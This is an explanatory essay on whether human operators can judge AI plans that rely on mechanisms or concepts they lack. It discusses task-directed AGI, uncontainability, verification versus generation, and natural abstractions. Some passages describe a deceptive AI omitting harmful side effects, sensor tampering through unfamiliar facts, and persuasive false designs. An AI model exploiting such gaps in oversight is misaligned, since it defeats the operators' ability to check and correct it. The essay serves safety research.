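# AI plans that rely on concepts or mechanisms humans lack the vocabulary to judge

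## What an operator needs in order to judge a plan

In some proposals for controlling powerful AI systems, the AI submits a plan, and human operators accept or reject it before anything happens. A plan here means a proposed course of action and any designs or procedures it uses. This arrangement protects the operators only if they can tell acceptable plans from unacceptable ones, which becomes doubtful once the AI knows things they don't. A plan might depend on a biological process that no scientist has discovered, or the AI might have worked out the plan using categories that match no human ones. An operator could then read the whole plan and still have no good grounds for approving it.

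The usual setting is a "task-directed" artificial general intelligence (AGI), a broadly capable AI that takes limited orders one at a time. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, contrasts this with an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the first a "genie" and the second a "sovereign". A genie finishes each job with a bounded amount of effort and can ask its users questions before and during the work. In the discussion below the entry, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sketched a process in which the humans choose a short-term objective, the AI describes a plan and its probable consequences, the humans check them, and the AI acts. The humans see the results before making their next request.

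*Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses the example of an AI given the task of painting every car on Earth pink. The AI should not choose poisonous paint because it is cheaper, and it should not build tiny machines that keep copying themselves after the last car is painted. It should also ask its users before developing any new technology for the job. This last requirement is sensible, but it means the operators have to judge the parts of the plan that nobody has seen before.

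### Finding a safe plan and knowing that it is safe

Yudkowsky gave the general problem a name in *Safe plan identification and verification*, a short entry from March 2016. The users supply training cases, instructions and answers to the AI's queries. This information has to achieve three things:

- (a) the AI can identify outcomes in which it has fulfilled the task;
- (b) the AI can generate an acceptable plan for reaching such an outcome without bad side effects;
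- (c) the user can verify that the plan really is acceptable, "via some series of further questions".

Requirements (a) and (b) concern what the AI knows, while (c) concerns what the user knows. An AI could find a safe plan and leave its operators unable to tell that it is safe. They might then reject a valuable plan, or approve it on trust, which gives little assurance because they would have approved a dangerous plan in the same way. Further questions help only if somebody thinks of the right one and gets an answer in terms they can use.

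Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted in the Arbital discussion that the human check was worthwhile. He argued that the process would soon become impractical if people had to take part in every medium- or long-term decision. An AI could instead predict what its users would say and consult them only occasionally. He argued that such an AI would fail catastrophically only if it predicted wrongly or if the version with real human checks would have failed too. Yudkowsky replied that a system searching for proposals that people would approve may find a lethal one that they approve by mistake. Whoever is right about prediction, (c) remains, because even a perfect prediction of an operator's verdict would repeat any mistake the operator makes through not understanding the plan.

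Operators need to judge what a plan does, why it should work, and whether the result is acceptable. Suppose the AI proposes self-copying machines for the cars. The operators need to know what the machines will do, including when they will stop, and they need some reason to believe that the machines will stop then. They also have to decide whether they want the world that results, including the pink cars and whatever else has changed.

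An operator who asks why a plan should work is asking about mechanisms, the causal processes by which the plan's steps produce their effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that philosophers have broadly adopted, in which a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions, organised in a certain way, are responsible for some phenomenon. In the greenhouse effect, for example, sunlight passes through the atmosphere, the Earth gives off infrared radiation, and certain gases absorb the infrared, so heat gets in more easily than it gets out. Knowing this, and not only that the planet is warm, lets a person work out what more of those gases would do, even if nobody has tried it.

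An operator who doesn't understand a plan's mechanism has to judge the plan on other grounds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare a model that gives predictions without explanations to an oracle. The only reasons to believe an oracle are external to what it says, such as its track record. A good record may be enough for routine work, but it is much weaker support for a plan with no precedent.

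Operators have most to contribute to the judgement of acceptability, because the AI is supposed to serve their goals, but this judgement depends on the other two. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, considers an AI that describes its actions in advance. The AI has to summarise, because a short conversation can't cover everything about the future. If it has misunderstood what people value, it may not know which details would horrify them, and it will have no reason to mention those. The guide concludes that a preview helps mainly in a middle range of cases, where the AI knows that some feature might bother its users but isn't sure that it would.

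### Four reasons a reviewer may fail

The simplest reason an operator can't judge a plan is that they lack a relevant fact. In 1937 a Tennessee drug company wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a drug against streptococcal infections, as a liquid. According to the FDA, the US drug regulator, the company's chief chemist found that it would dissolve in diethylene glycol. The company's laboratory approved the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company sent out 633 shipments without testing for toxicity. The chemist apparently did not know that the solvent was a deadly poison (EBSCO, *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths*). *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995) puts the deaths at 105.

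The reviewers in that laboratory got true answers to all their questions. They would have reached a different verdict if someone had also told them that the solvent destroys the kidneys, a fact everyone in the building would have understood. The medical literature of the time already covered the solvent. An AI's plan could depend on a fact that is in no literature, just as an air conditioner depends on a relation between pressure and temperature that a medieval engineer could not have looked up.

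Sometimes further explanation doesn't help, because the reviewer lacks a concept needed to understand it. A concept is a reusable unit of knowledge that groups cases together and supports predictions about them. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a beak. Someone who has grasped the concept can find beaks on birds they have never seen before. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of division, which a child can't grasp without understanding that repeatedly dividing a quantity makes it smaller but never brings it to zero. Until then, the child can watch someone halve a piece of string five times and still not see why the halving could go on forever.

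Adults are in the same position before a scientific revolution, if the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn was right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn held that scientists could make and understand certain statements only after a particular theory had appeared, and that those statements were nonsense in the older vocabulary. A missing concept is a bigger obstacle than a missing word. People seem to have some concepts they have no word for, and in those cases coining a word may be enough.

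A reviewer may also have a full set of concepts that classify things differently from the AI's. In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil. *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, from the Historical Society of the New York Courts, records that the naturalist Samuel Mitchill testified that "a whale is no more a fish than a man". The other side showed that people ordinarily counted whale oil as fish oil, and cited scripture. After 15 minutes the jury found for the fish oil inspector. More facts about the oil would not have helped, because the two sides classified whales differently.

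An ontology is the set of things and categories that a person or an AI uses to model the world. Kuhn argued that when two ontologies sort the same objects into incompatible groups, whole clusters of terms that define one another cannot be translated between them. For example, Ptolemy counted the Sun and the Moon as planets but not the Earth, while Copernicus counted the Earth but not the Sun or the Moon. Such a mismatch may well be more dangerous for an operator than a missing concept. Operators who lack a concept will often notice that they are lost, but if they hear a familiar word like "harmless", they may never learn that the AI's nearest category leaves out something people would call harm. Any translation, meaning a mapping from states of the AI's model of the world to states of the human model, has to deal with such mismatches.

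The remaining reason is quantity. Early chess engines ran on human chess knowledge. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the AlphaZero study, explains that they beat people because they could consider orders of magnitude more variations. A club player could follow any move in any of these variations, but there were far too many to go through.

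Having too much material to review is a different difficulty from missing facts, missing concepts or mismatched categories. More reviewers, more time or better software can reduce it, but they don't supply an idea that no reviewer has. Schut and colleagues make a similar distinction, setting aside superhuman performance that comes from computing power alone and studying both new knowledge and new ways of reasoning over old knowledge.

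The distinction is not perfectly sharp, though. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) ask the reader to imagine having no word for "house" and having to describe one every time. They concede that it may be possible to describe any concept in existing language, but the description would be long and cumbersome. So a plan that looks like ten thousand familiar steps may be short to someone who has the right concept. Extra reviewers might read all ten thousand steps and still not understand their purpose.

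### Human concepts and machine concepts

Been Kim, an AI researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in a 2022 keynote for a language that would let people learn from AI (ICLR abstract, *Beyond interpretability*). In a later talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) drew two overlapping circles, each standing for a vocabulary and the concepts it can describe. Circle H holds the concepts humans have, and circle M holds the concepts machines have. The overlap, M∩H, is what they share, H−M is what only humans have, and M−H is what only machines have.

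Kim first explained the circles using two people, then turned to machines. The Korean word *jeong* means a non-romantic attachment, somewhere between liking and love, that grows only with time. Kim said that to convey it properly to a foreigner, a Korean would have to explain a lot about Korean culture, and the listener would have to expand what they know. The gap between people and machines is probably greater, since they don't share even basics like having families or wanting to survive.

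The standard example from M−H is move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 Go match against the champion Lee Sedol. Everybody watching could see that the move put one stone on one point. They could also judge the result, because the rules of Go define winning, and AlphaGo won. But the experts did not know the reason for the move. Kim thought in 2023 that players could perhaps explain it in retrospect, over pages of detail, but did not know how to generalise it. By the definition above, that means they had a description of one case but no concept. The example is only suggestive, because AlphaGo also searched through a great many continuations, and some of the move's strength may have come from that computation. Hewitt and colleagues say only that AlphaGo "may have had" a general concept behind the move.

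Researchers look for concepts in a neural network by examining its activations, which are lists of numbers that each represent the network's internal state at one point in its computation. Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a direction in the space of these lists, which lets them search for concepts without knowing in advance what they are. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and that their search could miss concepts the network stores in another form.

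The size of M−H depends on what counts as a machine concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) defines one very broadly, as any property whose value for a given input is determined by some function of the machine, such as "the machine refuses to answer" or "neuron 1383 fires". Under this definition M−H is certainly not empty, but an operator need not worry about most of what it contains. Schut and colleagues require a concept to be useful for a task and to contain nothing superfluous, and they define a plan as a deliberate sequence of actions motivated by one or more concepts. Their stricter definition is better for vetting plans, because an unfamiliar concept matters to an operator when the plan depends on it. The broader definition does come with a useful test of understanding, in which a person tries to predict how the machine will classify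 cases they have not yet seen.

Even concepts in the overlap may mislead an operator. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be read off the network of AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself without seeing human games, so M∩H is real, at least in chess. But Hewitt and colleagues expect that seemingly shared concepts would turn out to differ on careful inspection. Two circles with crisp edges represent mismatched categories less well than missing concepts, because a near-match looks just like a match.

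H−M also matters because, in Kim's account, it contains the values that people care about and machines have no vocabulary to express. An AI without the vocabulary for one of those values could not warn its operators that a plan violates it. *Superintelligence 15* describes the same problem with previews.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi divide M−H further. People could acquire some unfamiliar machine concepts with effort, a good explanation or a suitable translation. Other concepts, which they call alien, play a causal role in the model's computation but are effectively untranslatable into human terms. They conjecture that few or no alien concepts are vital to how such systems behave, and acknowledge that they offer no argument for this. If they are right, operators can usually learn what they need to follow an unfamiliar plan. Otherwise, some plans will remain beyond them however much they study.

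Even on the hopeful view, the H that matters in an approval decision is smaller than the one in the picture, because it includes only the concepts the approvers have. Kim asked who should be learning from a superhuman machine, given that good doctors disagree about where the frontier of medicine lies. A plan for a new cancer treatment could rest entirely on concepts that some immunologist already has, and the three people who must approve it could still be unable to understand it.

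## Why a fully disclosed plan can still be beyond its reviewers

Even if an AI hides nothing and its operators can study the complete plan for as long as they like, they may still be unable to judge it. Yudkowsky's standard example is the air conditioner.

Suppose somebody in the tenth century received the exact blueprint of an air conditioner. They would understand the problem of cooling a house, though their own solution might be to build somewhere cooler or divert a stream through the living room. The blueprint shows a machine that squeezes a gas, which makes it hot. The hot gas gives up heat outdoors and turns into a liquid. The liquid passes through a narrow opening into lower pressure, where it evaporates and becomes very cold, and a fan blows air from the house over the cold pipes. The tenth-century reader could see every pipe in the drawing, but they would have no reason to expect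 cold air, because they don't know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity can drive a pump.

The blueprint is complete because it records the parts and how they fit together. It leaves out the relation between pressure and temperature, which is a fact about gases in general that the designer could rely on without drawing it. An AI's plan could be complete in the same way, listing every action the AI will take, and still leave a reader with no idea why those actions would produce the promised result or what else they would produce.

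### Strong uncontainability

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do there. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board. Outside the game, the novice can predict it quite well, because it won't take physical actions such as knocking the pieces over. Tic-tac-toe is so small that even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies.

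A fully disclosed plan is usually beyond its reviewers because the system that made it is more intelligent than they are. Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. But Yudkowsky points out that a system less competent than a person can also be unpredictable if it searches among options that people find hard to think about.

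Strong uncontainability adds the condition that the agent knows facts people lack and can use them to form strategies that people wouldn't recognise as effective, even if they were told the exact strategy but no further facts. Let W be the event that the plan works, B the exact blueprint, and F the missing background facts. For the tenth-century reader, P(W | B) is low, while P(W | B, F) is high.

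A chess novice facing Deep Blue knows all the rules, and the main difficulty is the number of possible moves to work through. The tenth-century reader could study the blueprint for years and still not learn how gases behave. This reader might be as clever as the engineer who designed the machine, since both are human. Intelligence still matters, because an agent needs it to discover new facts and turn them into plans.

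The definition is about whether people would expect the plan to work, but the same ignorance can keep them from seeing the harm it would do.

Someone who can't tell from a drawing of an air conditioner that the air will come out cold also can't tell what the refrigerant will do if it leaks. Even the engineers who understood the cooling didn't foresee that chlorofluorocarbons, once common refrigerants, would damage the ozone layer.

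### How likely such plans are

Yudkowsky gives two arguments for expecting strongly uncontainable agents. The first is that some domains are rich and only partly explored. His main example is human psychology, where the exploits people have already found were often surprising. The second is that people in the tenth century couldn't have anticipated the twentieth, although everyone involved was human. He asks why we should be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. He thinks that for most real-world problems, nobody in the tenth century could have verified the best solution available to modern science.

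The counterarguments start from domains that people know well. Chemists have measured the rules of chemistry very precisely and know how they arise from the behaviour of molecules, so they can be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold using ordinary non-radioactive reagents. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations, also provides some weak evidence. If faster-than-light travel were possible, their absence would be even harder to explain, so it probably isn't possible for anyone.

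These considerations help an operator reject a plan whose promised result is impossible, but they help less when the result is possible. A pharmacologist can know all the relevant laws of chemistry and still not know what a new molecule will do in a human body. I think the size of the gap is the more serious reason to doubt the historical argument.

The blueprint and its reader are a thousand years apart, and the reader lacks basic physics. An AI a few years ahead of human science would presumably produce fewer such plans, and those would more likely depend on biology or psychology than on new laws of nature.

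Yudkowsky also leaves open whether there are domains humans could never understand, where people would be like a chimpanzee looking at an air conditioner, unable to follow the explanation even after seeing the machine work. Strong uncontainability doesn't require such a limit, since the tenth-century reader could learn the physics.

### Soares's case against relying on outputs

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, asks what reason people about to launch an AGI would have to believe that it will probably do something good. They might have reviewed its plan so thoroughly that the AI's motives no longer matter, which he calls output evaluation. They might instead understand how the AI thinks, or have watched it succeed at many similar tasks. Soares is pessimistic about all three, but least pessimistic about understanding the AI's thinking.

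Soares has in mind plans ambitious enough to end the period in which somebody could build an AI that kills everyone. Yudkowsky calls an action with that effect a "pivotal act". Soares thinks output evaluation isn't enough for such plans, for two reasons.

His first example is a plan written as an enormous string of bits that will control the AI's physical actions. The reviewers decode it and find instructions for making long strands of DNA. The strands supposedly code for a protein factory, which can build a general-purpose factory for molecular machines. The reviewers can read every letter of the DNA, but they would struggle to confirm that this is "all and only" what the plan does.

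Confirming that the DNA codes only for a protein factory is much harder than confirming that it codes for one, because the reviewers have to rule out every other effect in every environment the proteins might reach. Software that predicts how a protein folds would help, but a protein's shape alone doesn't reveal everything the protein will do among other molecules.

Soares's other reason is that a real plan is "less like a story and more like a tree". Suppose the AI proposes to build a laboratory, run experiments, think about the results, build the protein factory, and then keep experimenting until it has the machines it set out to build. Its later steps depend on what it finds. Ten experiments with only three possible results each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences of results. The AI probably hasn't worked out its response to most of them, so it couldn't disclose the full plan even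 if it tried. The operators would be approving the AI's way of choosing later steps. As Soares says, they would then have to trust the system's thinking and its idea of what is good, so they would again need to understand how it thinks.

Unlike the air conditioner problem, this one could arise even if the operators understood all the science. As a partial remedy, they could approve one experiment at a time and look at the results before allowing the next. That would take longer, and they would still have to judge each experiment before it ran, including any that might itself be dangerous. If a step involves an unfamiliar strand of DNA, approving that step separately doesn't tell them what the strand does.

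### Point 30

Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to be lethal includes a general argument (point 30) that people can't ensure a pivotal act, meaning one powerful enough to save the world, is safe by checking the AI's output. If people can't already perform the act, he argues, the AI must have figured out something about the world that they don't know. At the least, it knows that a certain sequence of actions leads to the desired result. People therefore can't rely on their own knowledge to work out everything the sequence will do. He adds that an AI whose actions people could fully understand in advance would be much weaker than humans in that domain.

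This argument has a gap. Someone who doesn't know a password can't log in, but they can check a password in a second once they have it. Similarly, people who don't know which actions would work may still be able to see that they work once somebody points them out. The conclusion follows only if the AI's new knowledge is more like the physics behind the air conditioner than like a password. Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect this in the preceding point of the list. An AI's outputs pass through the real world before they have their consequences, and the real world is a huge domain compared with a login screen, and one that people only partly know.

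### Supplying the missing facts

The simplest reply to the air conditioner example is that the AI could include the background facts with its plan. By the definition of strong uncontainability, the reader's difficulty disappears once they have those facts. If each fact has its own small test, the reader can also check the explanation piece by piece instead of taking it on trust. For example, a person in the tenth century could squeeze air in a closed cylinder and feel it get warmer, without building the whole machine.

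This works well for showing why the plan should succeed but less well for side effects, because the AI chooses which facts to include. An explanation of pressure and temperature can be true and fully account for the cooling without mentioning the ozone layer. An honest AI might omit the effect on ozone because it doesn't know about it, and a deceptive one might omit it deliberately. The reader also has to be able to learn the facts, which may take much longer when they involve new concepts.

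In a more ambitious version of this reply, an AI writes the textbook that humans would have written decades from now on how to build AI that does what people intend. In a discussion of Soares's argument, one participant expected that people could understand such a book well enough to rely on it. The participant said that an argument can fool someone who has just read it, but that it is much harder to fool a group of smart people who spend months trying to understand every concept and looking for loopholes. Another participant was less confident, because practically everyone has found an argument compelling and discovered much later that it was wrong. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem for eleven years before somebody found the flaw, and Kempe wasn't trying to deceive them.

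Yudkowsky has given rough figures for a case like this. He was asked to imagine two copies of himself who each spend N years on a textbook, one writing an honest solution and the other a false one designed to convince him. He receives one of the books and has to become 90% confident about which it is. If the false book had to lead him to a particular bad outcome, such as a design that hands the universe to its writer, he thought he might spot it on a first reading when N was 200. At 200,000, he thought he would be "just screwed". If any lethal mistake would do, he didn't expect to reach 90% confidence without spending about as much time as the writer had.

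These are guesses about an imaginary case, but they make Yudkowsky's position more specific than point 30 does. He accepts that a person can sometimes check a large body of work faster than its author produced it. Whether this is possible depends on how much thought went into the work and how many different ways the author could win. It also matters a lot whether the author is hostile. Yudkowsky said that if he knew aligned people had written the textbook, he would gather a team to implement it, and that understanding it well enough to do so would settle most of what could be checked.

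### Is checking easier than inventing?

Christiano (2022) replied to Yudkowsky's list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calling the claim that humans couldn't verify an AI's pivotal proposals "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He cited practical experience in research and development, where he thinks verification is much easier than invention in virtually every domain. People who share this view can point out that a mediocre computer scientist can often recognise an important new idea that they could never have had. It is also far easier to see that quantum mechanics explains the existing observations than to come up with the theory, and easier to test a computer chip than to design and build one.

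Christiano also doubted that early transformative systems would be as alien as Yudkowsky expects. He thought AI might build most of its scientific knowledge through explicit reasoning and experiment, in a way human scientists would recognise. He also thought it might transform the world through speed and low cost well before it needed a superhuman understanding of most things. If so, operators would struggle to review many important plans because they contain too much material, rather than because they rely on mechanisms unknown to humans.

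Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that uncheckable plans can exist. In the same essay, he lists difficulties that he considers at least as serious as Yudkowsky's. One is that an AI might tamper with sensors by exploiting facts totally unfamiliar to humans, who couldn't recognise the tampering even after examining the proposed actions for a very long time. Another is that, for many years, some bad actions may have no consequences that people can understand. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how soon operators will have to deal with uncheckable plans and how much useful work can be done before then.

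*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) takes nearly the opposite view of everyday experience. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, believes that if he picked a random object in his house, such as his keyboard, chair, refrigerator or water bottle, and researched it in depth, he would usually find it bad in some way he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. In the discussion, he gives the example of a chair, desk and screen that hold his neck at an awkward angle. He adjusts without thinking, and his neck hurts only later. The buyer doesn't know what to look for, so the maker has little reason to get it right. Wentworth expects the same to happen when people delegate difficult work to AI.

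Several readers objected that this shows only that checking is hard, not that it is harder than inventing. Sitting in a chair to see if it's comfortable, for example, is still much easier than making one. The objection seems right, which means the two sides are partly talking about different things. Someone hiring an expert mainly needs checking to be easier than doing the job themselves, while someone approving a dangerous plan needs checking to be easy enough to do properly. Wentworth makes this point about AI risk, arguing that a single property that is necessary for survival and hard to verify is enough to cause the problem, however many others are easy to verify.

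People on both sides sometimes appeal to computer science. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most experts believe some of these problems are hard to solve. But *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* points out that this comparison covers only problems chosen because checking is easy. It offers a counterexample outside NP. Anyone can write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running, but no general procedure can determine for every program whether it halts.

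One reply in the discussion was that a customer doesn't need such a procedure. If they order a program that halts and receive one that is hard to judge, they can ask for one that obviously halts. This is a good answer to the counterexample, and operators could use the same rule for plans, though they would reject some good ones. But the rule protects them only when they notice that they can't judge what they have received, and an opponent would look for a program that seems obviously fine but isn't.

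The answer also varies a great deal from task to task. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives examples across the range:

| Task | Checking compared with producing an answer |
|---|---|
| Sudoku puzzle | Much easier |
| Building a large website | Much easier, since anyone can see whether it works |
| Adding two 900-digit numbers | About the same |
| Fact-checking an essay | Can take longer than writing it |
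| Proposing a new diet | Much harder, since finding out whether it benefits people takes years |

Wei also notes that preparation can make checking easier. A teacher with an answer key can mark a competition problem at once, and a programmer with good test cases can check new code quickly. But whoever prepares the key or the tests has to know what a good answer looks like. A plan that uses a new biological mechanism seems more like the diet than the Sudoku, at least when it comes to checking its long-term effects.

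### Finding a flaw and ruling out flaws

In the most promising version of Christiano's position, an operator asks other AI systems to search a plan for flaws, and then judges the flaws they report. This could work because confirming a flaw can be easier than finding it, as is usually the case with security flaws in software. A participant in the discussion of *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* had looked at entries from a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and reported that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look.

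Reviewers have difficulty when the AI systems stop reporting problems. A critic in the discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research* gave the example of asking an AI whether a research paper is missing a key idea. If the AI says yes and names the idea, a person can usually check. If it says the paper looks good, the person can't check that nothing is missing. The critic had run into a small example while looking up how quickly nerve cells reabsorb certain signalling chemicals. One source implied about 1 millisecond and others about 10. Repeating the measurements wouldn't have resolved the disagreement, because both results were repeatable. According to the critic, one of them relied on an unstated assumption and measured something else.

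Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, accepts in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) that noticing such a mistake takes conceptual thinking, but replies that experiments can often settle the matter once someone has raised the possibility. He sorts research by how it can be evaluated. Some work has a clear numerical score. Ordinary science has experiments, predictions and sometimes formal methods, and he thinks humans have a fairly good record of evaluating it. In philosophy or long-range forecasting, people mostly have to think and argue, and they keep disagreeing, so he is less confident about AI work of that kind.

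Splitting the review into small parts might not be enough. Carlsmith imagines a huge team of ordinary online workers trying to evaluate new string theory research. They seem poorly placed to do it, even with the task broken into pieces and AI systems debating the points in front of them. Experts reviewing superhuman work could be in the same position. Carlsmith's own hopes concern AI at the level of the best human researchers, a much less demanding case. As direct checking gets weaker, he would put more weight on evidence about the process that produced the work, including how the AI behaves elsewhere and what researchers can see of its internal workings.

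How much this matters for a given plan depends on how many mistakes the operators can tolerate. Reviewers of scientific papers don't catch every error, and nobody expects them to. One participant in the discussion of *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* said that if missing an error meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The reply was that nobody would feel competent to write papers either, and that for much delegated work a meaningful chance of catching a fraud is enough.

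Christiano's argument is strongest for plans where operators can test the parts, reject anything unclear and recover from what they miss. It would apply to a new car paint that operators can try on a few cars first, even if the pigment came from chemistry they don't know well. Soares and Yudkowsky are concerned with plans in which one missed effect could be fatal and there is no second attempt. Their argument would apply to machines that copy themselves until every car is pink, because the operators would have to be sure in advance that the copying would stop.

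## How far machine concepts differ from human ones

Operators would find it easier to judge AI plans if capable AIs sorted the world into much the same categories as people do. A plan might still contain unfamiliar steps, but a word like "harmless" would cover the same cases for people and AIs. In Kim's two-circle diagram, one region represents concepts that only machines have. Researchers disagree about how large that region is and whether it shrinks as AI improves.

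### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), John Wentworth set out an influential argument for expecting humans and machines to share concepts. It starts from the fact that most details of a physical system make no difference to anything far away. A gear consists of an enormous number of jostling atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation. If balls bounce around a closed box for long enough, chaos wipes out all usable information about where they started, and only their number, their total energy and the volume of the box still help with prediction.

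An agent with limited memory does well to track summaries like these and forget the rest. Wentworth's hypothesis has three parts:

- abstractability: for most physical systems, a short summary holds all the information that matters far away;
- human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language;
- convergence: a wide variety of minds learn approximately the same summaries.

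The way children learn words gives the hypothesis some support. A child can learn the word "dog" from a handful of examples, even though those examples fit a vast number of possible groupings, so the child must already have had something close to the right one in mind. When Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) reviewed the evidence from neural networks in *Natural Abstractions*, they found it more mixed. Different image-recognition networks often develop similar internal parts, but on one mathematical task, networks with the same design and the same order of training data still learned different representations.

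### When a concept is sure to translate

A latent variable is something a model uses to explain observations but doesn't observe directly, as a doctor might explain a fever and a rash by an infection. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when one agent can be certain that a latent variable in its own model has a counterpart in another agent's model.

Suppose Alice and Bob both observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and make identical predictions about them. They may explain what they see in completely different ways, as long as each one's latent accounts for the whole connection between the two parts. Alice's latent, Λ, is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

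- Mediation: given Λ, the parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, at least approximately. Measuring any fair-sized chunk of the gas reveals the temperature of every other chunk. Given the temperature, the exact motion of the molecules in one chunk provides no further information about a chunk some distance away.

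Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Alice's latent is natural, any latent Bob uses determines it. X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, so all the information they share has to pass through it. Anything Alice can work out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone is information they share, so Bob's latent must contain it.

Natural latents are also the only ones sure to translate if nothing more is known about Bob. He could use X₁ itself as his latent, since it trivially accounts for the connection between X₁ and X₂. Translation would then be guaranteed only if Alice's latent could be recovered from X₁ alone. Bob could equally use X₂, so her latent must also be recoverable from X₂ alone.

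### A coin flipped 2,000 times

The coin example shows how both conditions can hold approximately. Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000. She treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely for the coin's bias, the probability p that it lands heads. If the first batch contains 700 heads, she will expect roughly 700 in the second, so for her the batches are not independent. If someone tells her that p is exactly 0.7, the first batch no longer helps her predict the second. The bias therefore satisfies mediation exactly.

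The coin's bias, p, satisfies redundancy only approximately. Each batch of 1,000 flips gives an estimate of p with a standard error of at most √(0.25/1,000), or about 0.016, so the two estimates will nearly agree. If there were only three flips in total, they would still be independent given the bias, but nobody could work out the bias from one flip, so it would no longer be a natural latent.

Wentworth and Lorell quantify the approximation using a simpler quantity, the median of a batch, which for coin flips is the side that came up more often. The two batches have different medians only about 2% of the time. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first batch's median, where one bit is the uncertainty in a single fair toss. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, anyone whose latent makes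 the batches independent has at most twice this average uncertainty about the median, or about 0.12 bits.

This limit applies even if Bob's way of thinking is very strange. He might never have thought of probability and instead describe the coin by how its metal is distributed and how Carol's thumb moves. As long as his description makes the two batches independent, it also almost completely determines which side came up more often.

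### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem is most reassuring to an operator about concepts people already have. If a human concept is a natural latent, an AI that predicts the same things must have the information needed to express it, however odd the AI's ontology is.

The theorem is much less reassuring when the AI has a concept that people lack. The AI then takes Alice's place and the operator takes Bob's. The operator's model is guaranteed to determine the AI's concept only if the operator predicts the relevant observations as well as the AI does. The tenth-century reader of the air conditioner blueprint doesn't meet this condition, because the engineer expects cold air and the reader doesn't. An AI whose plan depends on an undiscovered mechanism is in the same position as the engineer.

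Some systems have no useful natural latent. In a precisely built machine, the position of one arm may be consistent with several operations, so no small part reveals what the whole machine is doing. Watching the machine over time may solve this, but operators who have to approve a design before anyone builds it can't do that. Even where a translation exists, Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

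### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Researchers can measure whether real AI systems converge. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. It gives three reasons. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

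Huh and colleagues' best-known test compared models that had learned only from images with models that had learned only from text. They took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and gave the pictures to the vision models and the captions to the language models. For each picture, they listed the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with the language model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. A score of 1 would mean identical lists, and chance would give about 0.01. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

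Two years later, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) called the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but said there was no consensus on what the models were converging to. Recent disputes are mostly about how much the models have in common.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that bigger models can score higher on similarity measures without agreeing more. Some measures rise automatically when a network uses longer lists of numbers. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score by luck. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

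This changed the results for measures that compare all the distances in a dataset at once. On one such measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by comparing lists of nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are becoming more alike in which things they represent as close to each other, but not in how close.

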